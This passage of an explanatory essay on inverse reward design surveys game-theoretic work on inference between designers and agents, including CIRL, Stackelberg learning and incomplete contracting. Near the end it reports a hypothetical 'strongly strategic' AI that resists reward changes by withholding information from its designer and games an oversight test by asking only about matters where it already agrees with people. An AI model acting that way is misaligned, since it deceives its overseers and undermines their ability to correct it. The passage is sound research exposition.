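A leader who errs therefore reveals how strong the preference is. If the observer thinks gaps of 1 and 10 equally likely beforehand, scores of 0 and 3 raise the probability of the larger gap to 0.62. Scores of 1 and 2 lower it to 0.03, so the mistake is far more informative than the right choice. If the leader faces many similar prompts and sends 0 and 3 in a share q of them, the observer can estimate the gap directly:

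g = ln(q / (1 − q)) / (0.46β).

The observer has to know β to use this formula. A careful leader with a weak preference can make mistakes as often as a careless leader with a strong one, so the observer can infer only the product of β and g from the choices alone. Strong preferences are also hard to measure because the leader rarely makes mistakes. At a gap of 20, the leader would send the worse scores only about once in 9,600 prompts.

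The observer also needs to know whether the leader understands the game. If the leader passes on the learned values unchanged, as many developers do, scores of 1 and 2 mean a gap of exactly 1, but if the leader considered exaggerating, the same scores are only evidence that the gap is probably small. The observer needs to know the KL weight λ too. Scores of 0 and 3 make the neutral answer 69 percent likely if λ is 1 but only 23 percent likely if λ is 3, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't tell what behaviour the leader wanted.

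### Leaders who learn about followers

Mistakes are also useful to a leader who wants to learn about a follower. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) study a leader who knows the rules of the game but not the follower's payoffs. Inverse game theory infers payoffs from how people play. Earlier work on Stackelberg games found that if the follower always gives a best response, the number of commitments the leader has to try can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the game.

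A follower who makes mistakes according to the quantal response rule is much easier to learn about. If the leader has m actions and can see the probabilities with which the follower responds, m suitable commitments are enough, however many actions the follower has. A leader who sees only one action at a time needs more trials, with the number roughly proportional to 1/ε² for a precision of ε, but that number no longer grows exponentially.

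Their example shows why this matters. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Row 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect follower always picks option 2, so the leader should play row 2 but can't learn how strongly the follower prefers option 2. Suppose instead that the follower picks each option with probability proportional to exp(7.6 × payoff), where Wu and Fang's group take the value 7.6 from experiments with people. This follower picks option 1 about 32 percent of the time, so row 2 earns the leader −30.8 on average, while row 1 earns 32.5. The leader can also work out from the frequencies that the follower's two payoffs differ by ln(0.68/0.32)/7.6, or about 0.1.

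Only differences between the follower's payoffs within a row can be recovered, because adding the same amount to every payoff in a row doesn't change the follower's behavior. This doesn't hurt the leader, whose best strategy also stays the same. IRD can't recover an amount added to every reward either, but there the ambiguity can mislead a robot that plans for the worst case.

A leader can also choose commitments that will reveal more about the follower, whereas Rob often has only one proxy to learn from. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) have the leader move so that the follower would take very different paths under different possible objectives. In simulations with virtual robots, this identified the follower's objective faster than moving at random. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen,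 Lei and colleagues (2025) have the leader also weigh the value of what an action would teach it against the action's cost. They prove that the leader's estimates converge on the truth, and that with quadratic costs the leader's strategy approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) comes closer to Rob's situation, because its learner tries to help the person it learns from. But the learner leads and the person follows. In one example, the learner decides which doors in a maze to unlock, and the person, who knows where the target is, chooses a route. Each layout is in effect a new environment, and the person's route through it provides new evidence about the shared reward. In the experiments, this learner estimated the reward much more accurately than one that watched a person in a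 fixed environment.

### A designer who expects interpretation

Alice chose her proxy for a follower who would take it literally. If she knows that Rob will interpret it instead, that proxy may no longer be her best choice.

Alice might, for instance, write −10 for lava as a warning. The warning has no effect in IRD if the training environment has no lava, but Rob might seem able to use it by assuming that Alice is teaching him. In Milli and Dragan's model of teaching, the robot learns to expect a teacher, the teacher adapts to that robot, and this can continue for any number of steps.

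These steps don't help with lava. An IRD agent forms the same beliefs whether the proxy gives lava 0 or −10, so a teacher has no reason to prefer either. A robot that knows how the teacher chooses therefore learns nothing from the −10, and further steps don't change this. The −10 can work as a warning only through a convention from outside the model, such as the ordinary understanding that a large negative number means "keep away".

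Conventions are risky when the two sides assume different ones, as an example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows. A person and a robot are trying to find the best of several slot machines, each of which either pays out or doesn't. The person suggests a machine and sees the result, while the robot sees the suggestion and decides which machine to play. If the person suggests the same machine again after a win and picks one at random after a loss, the robot can reconstruct the results, and the pair can do as well as a single ideal learner. The opposite convention, repeating after a loss and switching after a win, would be just as informative. But if the person uses one convention and the robot assumes the other, the pair can end up with the worst possible result. The risk is smaller when the person's own choices also earn rewards, because the person then has a reason not to repeat a losing choice.

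*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already described a game in which a person has reason to teach a robot. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot learns from what the person does, not from a proxy reward the person writes, and both benefit if it learns quickly.

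In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts by thinking every θ is equally likely, and that θ is 0.53. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot concludes that θ is above 1/2 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.06 less, but the robot's are worth 2.3 more. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

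Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if alone. The paper proves that acting this way is not always best for the person. In its navigation example, an expert's route went to the place with the highest reward, and the robot learned little else. A route designed for teaching visited both high-reward areas and improved the robot's estimate of the reward.

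Games where each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is the person's knowledge of the reward, so the game reduces exactly to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator. The best joint plan depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about the reward. But the plan assumes that the person and the robot agreed on it beforehand, and the slot machine example shows what can happen if they didn't.

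The asymmetry that Milli and Dragan proved for literal and pedagogic people holds at every step of their sequence. So if Rob can't tell which of two neighbouring steps Alice is at, he is safer assuming the lower one.

### Giving up payoff to be understood

A leader may also act differently because the follower is still learning the leader's strategy. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies followers who can't see how likely the leader is to take each action and estimate this from its earlier actions. For example, pedestrians may estimate how likely a self-driving car is to stop from how often it has stopped before. The follower infers what the leader tends to do rather than what it wants, but the leader still has to consider how its actions will affect the follower's estimate.

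In the earlier game with rows Top and Bottom, if the leader commits to Top with a probability of 0.49 and the follower knows this, the follower picks Right and the leader earns 3.49. If the follower has instead seen only one earlier action and expects more of the same, the follower picks Left after seeing Top and Right after seeing Bottom. The leader then earns 2.51 on average, less than the 3 from always playing Bottom. Even after 100 observations, the 0.49 strategy averages only about 2.7, because Top often makes up more than half of the observed actions by chance. Playing Top a quarter of the time would earn 3.25 after as many observations.

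Karabag and colleagues call the leader's loss from having a strategy that is hard to infer the "inferability gap". In a range of games, they prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of interactions, and that it is smaller when the leader's strategy is less random. A leader who always does the same thing has no gap after a single interaction. In their experiment with a simulated car, people responded better to less random strategies, so the car did better, even though those strategies would have done worse against a fully informed follower.

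### When the two sides want different things

A leader who steers a follower against the follower's interests can do worse if the follower infers the leader's aim. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, by Wu and colleagues, considers a defender who adds rewards to decoys and an attacker who takes those rewards at face value. Suppose a real target in the north is worth 5 to the attacker, a decoy in the south looks worth 3, and the defender adds 2.1 to the decoy. The decoy now looks worth 5.1, so the attacker goes south. But if the attacker thinks there is a probability s that the added reward is worthless bait, going south is worth only 5.1 − 2.1s, and a suspicion of 5 percent is enough to send the attacker north.

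With a larger addition, the attacker would need more doubt to go north. If the addition were 3, s would have to be above one-third. But a more generous reward might look more suspicious, which the model of a literal attacker can't account for.

If the follower really receives the reward, inferring the leader's motive doesn't make the reward worth less. A household paid to save electricity keeps the money whatever the company's reasons. But if the household infers that each unit saved is worth far more to the company than the payment, it can hold out for a better offer. The company can prevent this only if it can credibly refuse to revise its offer.

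IRD assumes that Rob will use what he infers to serve Alice, but the same posterior would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to work against her. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell assumes no such conflict between one designer and one robot, because the robot has no prior preferences. He does expect conflict when a system has both a designer and a user. If their aims differ, each may hide preferences that someone could later use against them. Both would then have reason to write rewards that reveal less, and an agent that assumed they were sincere would draw the wrong conclusions.

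### The reward as an incomplete contract

Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can set incentives for an agent, such as an employee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between the two. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts almost never do, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in reward functions are just as routine and predictable.

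The comparison with the usual principal–agent problem is imperfect, because there the agent hides something, such as the cost of the work or the effort it involves. Wu and colleagues point out that neither is typically hidden in reward design. With artificial agents, the principal has the private information, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes misalignment entirely to this difference.

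An owner can sometimes align a manager's interests with the firm's by selling the firm to the manager. The equivalent for Rob would be to receive the true reward, but Alice can't write it down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest getting closer to it by rewarding an agent for the wider results of its work. For example, a program that tags photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the network's growth and lose reward for bad publicity. These measures are proxies too, so the resulting reward would be closer to the true one but still wouldn't match it.

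A literal agent can still end up in conflict with its designer, because it pursues the proxy even when doing so harms the designer's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic". A "strongly strategic" system would also resist changes to its reward, perhaps by withholding information that might lead the designer to rewrite it. They suggest that a designer might learn something about such a system's alignment from how readily it asks for human input, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from human intervention. But the system could defeat this test by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with people.

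Their list of reasons for incomplete contracts also exposes an assumption in IRD. When the training environment contains no lava, IRD draws the same conclusion from a missing lava penalty whatever the reason for the omission. The reasons on their list would justify different conclusions:

| Why the penalty is missing | What Rob could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|
| Alice didn't think of lava | Nothing beyond his prior |
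| Working out the penalty wasn't worth the effort | Lava is probably rare, or not very harmful |
| Alice had no way to describe or detect lava | Lava may matter a great deal |
| Alice plans to revise the reward later | He should wait or ask |
| Alice expects somebody else to fill the gap | He should look for a relevant rule or custom |

Designers may also distort a weight on purpose. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Speed is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers, so the best reward for speed may be lower than speed is worth.

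IRD can cope with this kind of distortion better than with an omission, because it evaluates a weight by the behaviour that results. The weight doesn't have to express what the designer values, just as the teacher can give marks for homework only to make students study. The agent does, however, need an accurate model of the follower that the designer had in mind.

The law has another way to deal with gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it because courts and customs supply an implied term against breaking things, and a worker who ignored that term might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. For an IRD agent, these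 norms could inform the prior, which determines everything the agent believes about lava. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to language models, but describes the theory's specific implications for them as underexplored.

A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should probably knock the vase over to save time, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an agent to be able to find out what the people around it would expect. They think writing all such expectations into the agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract.
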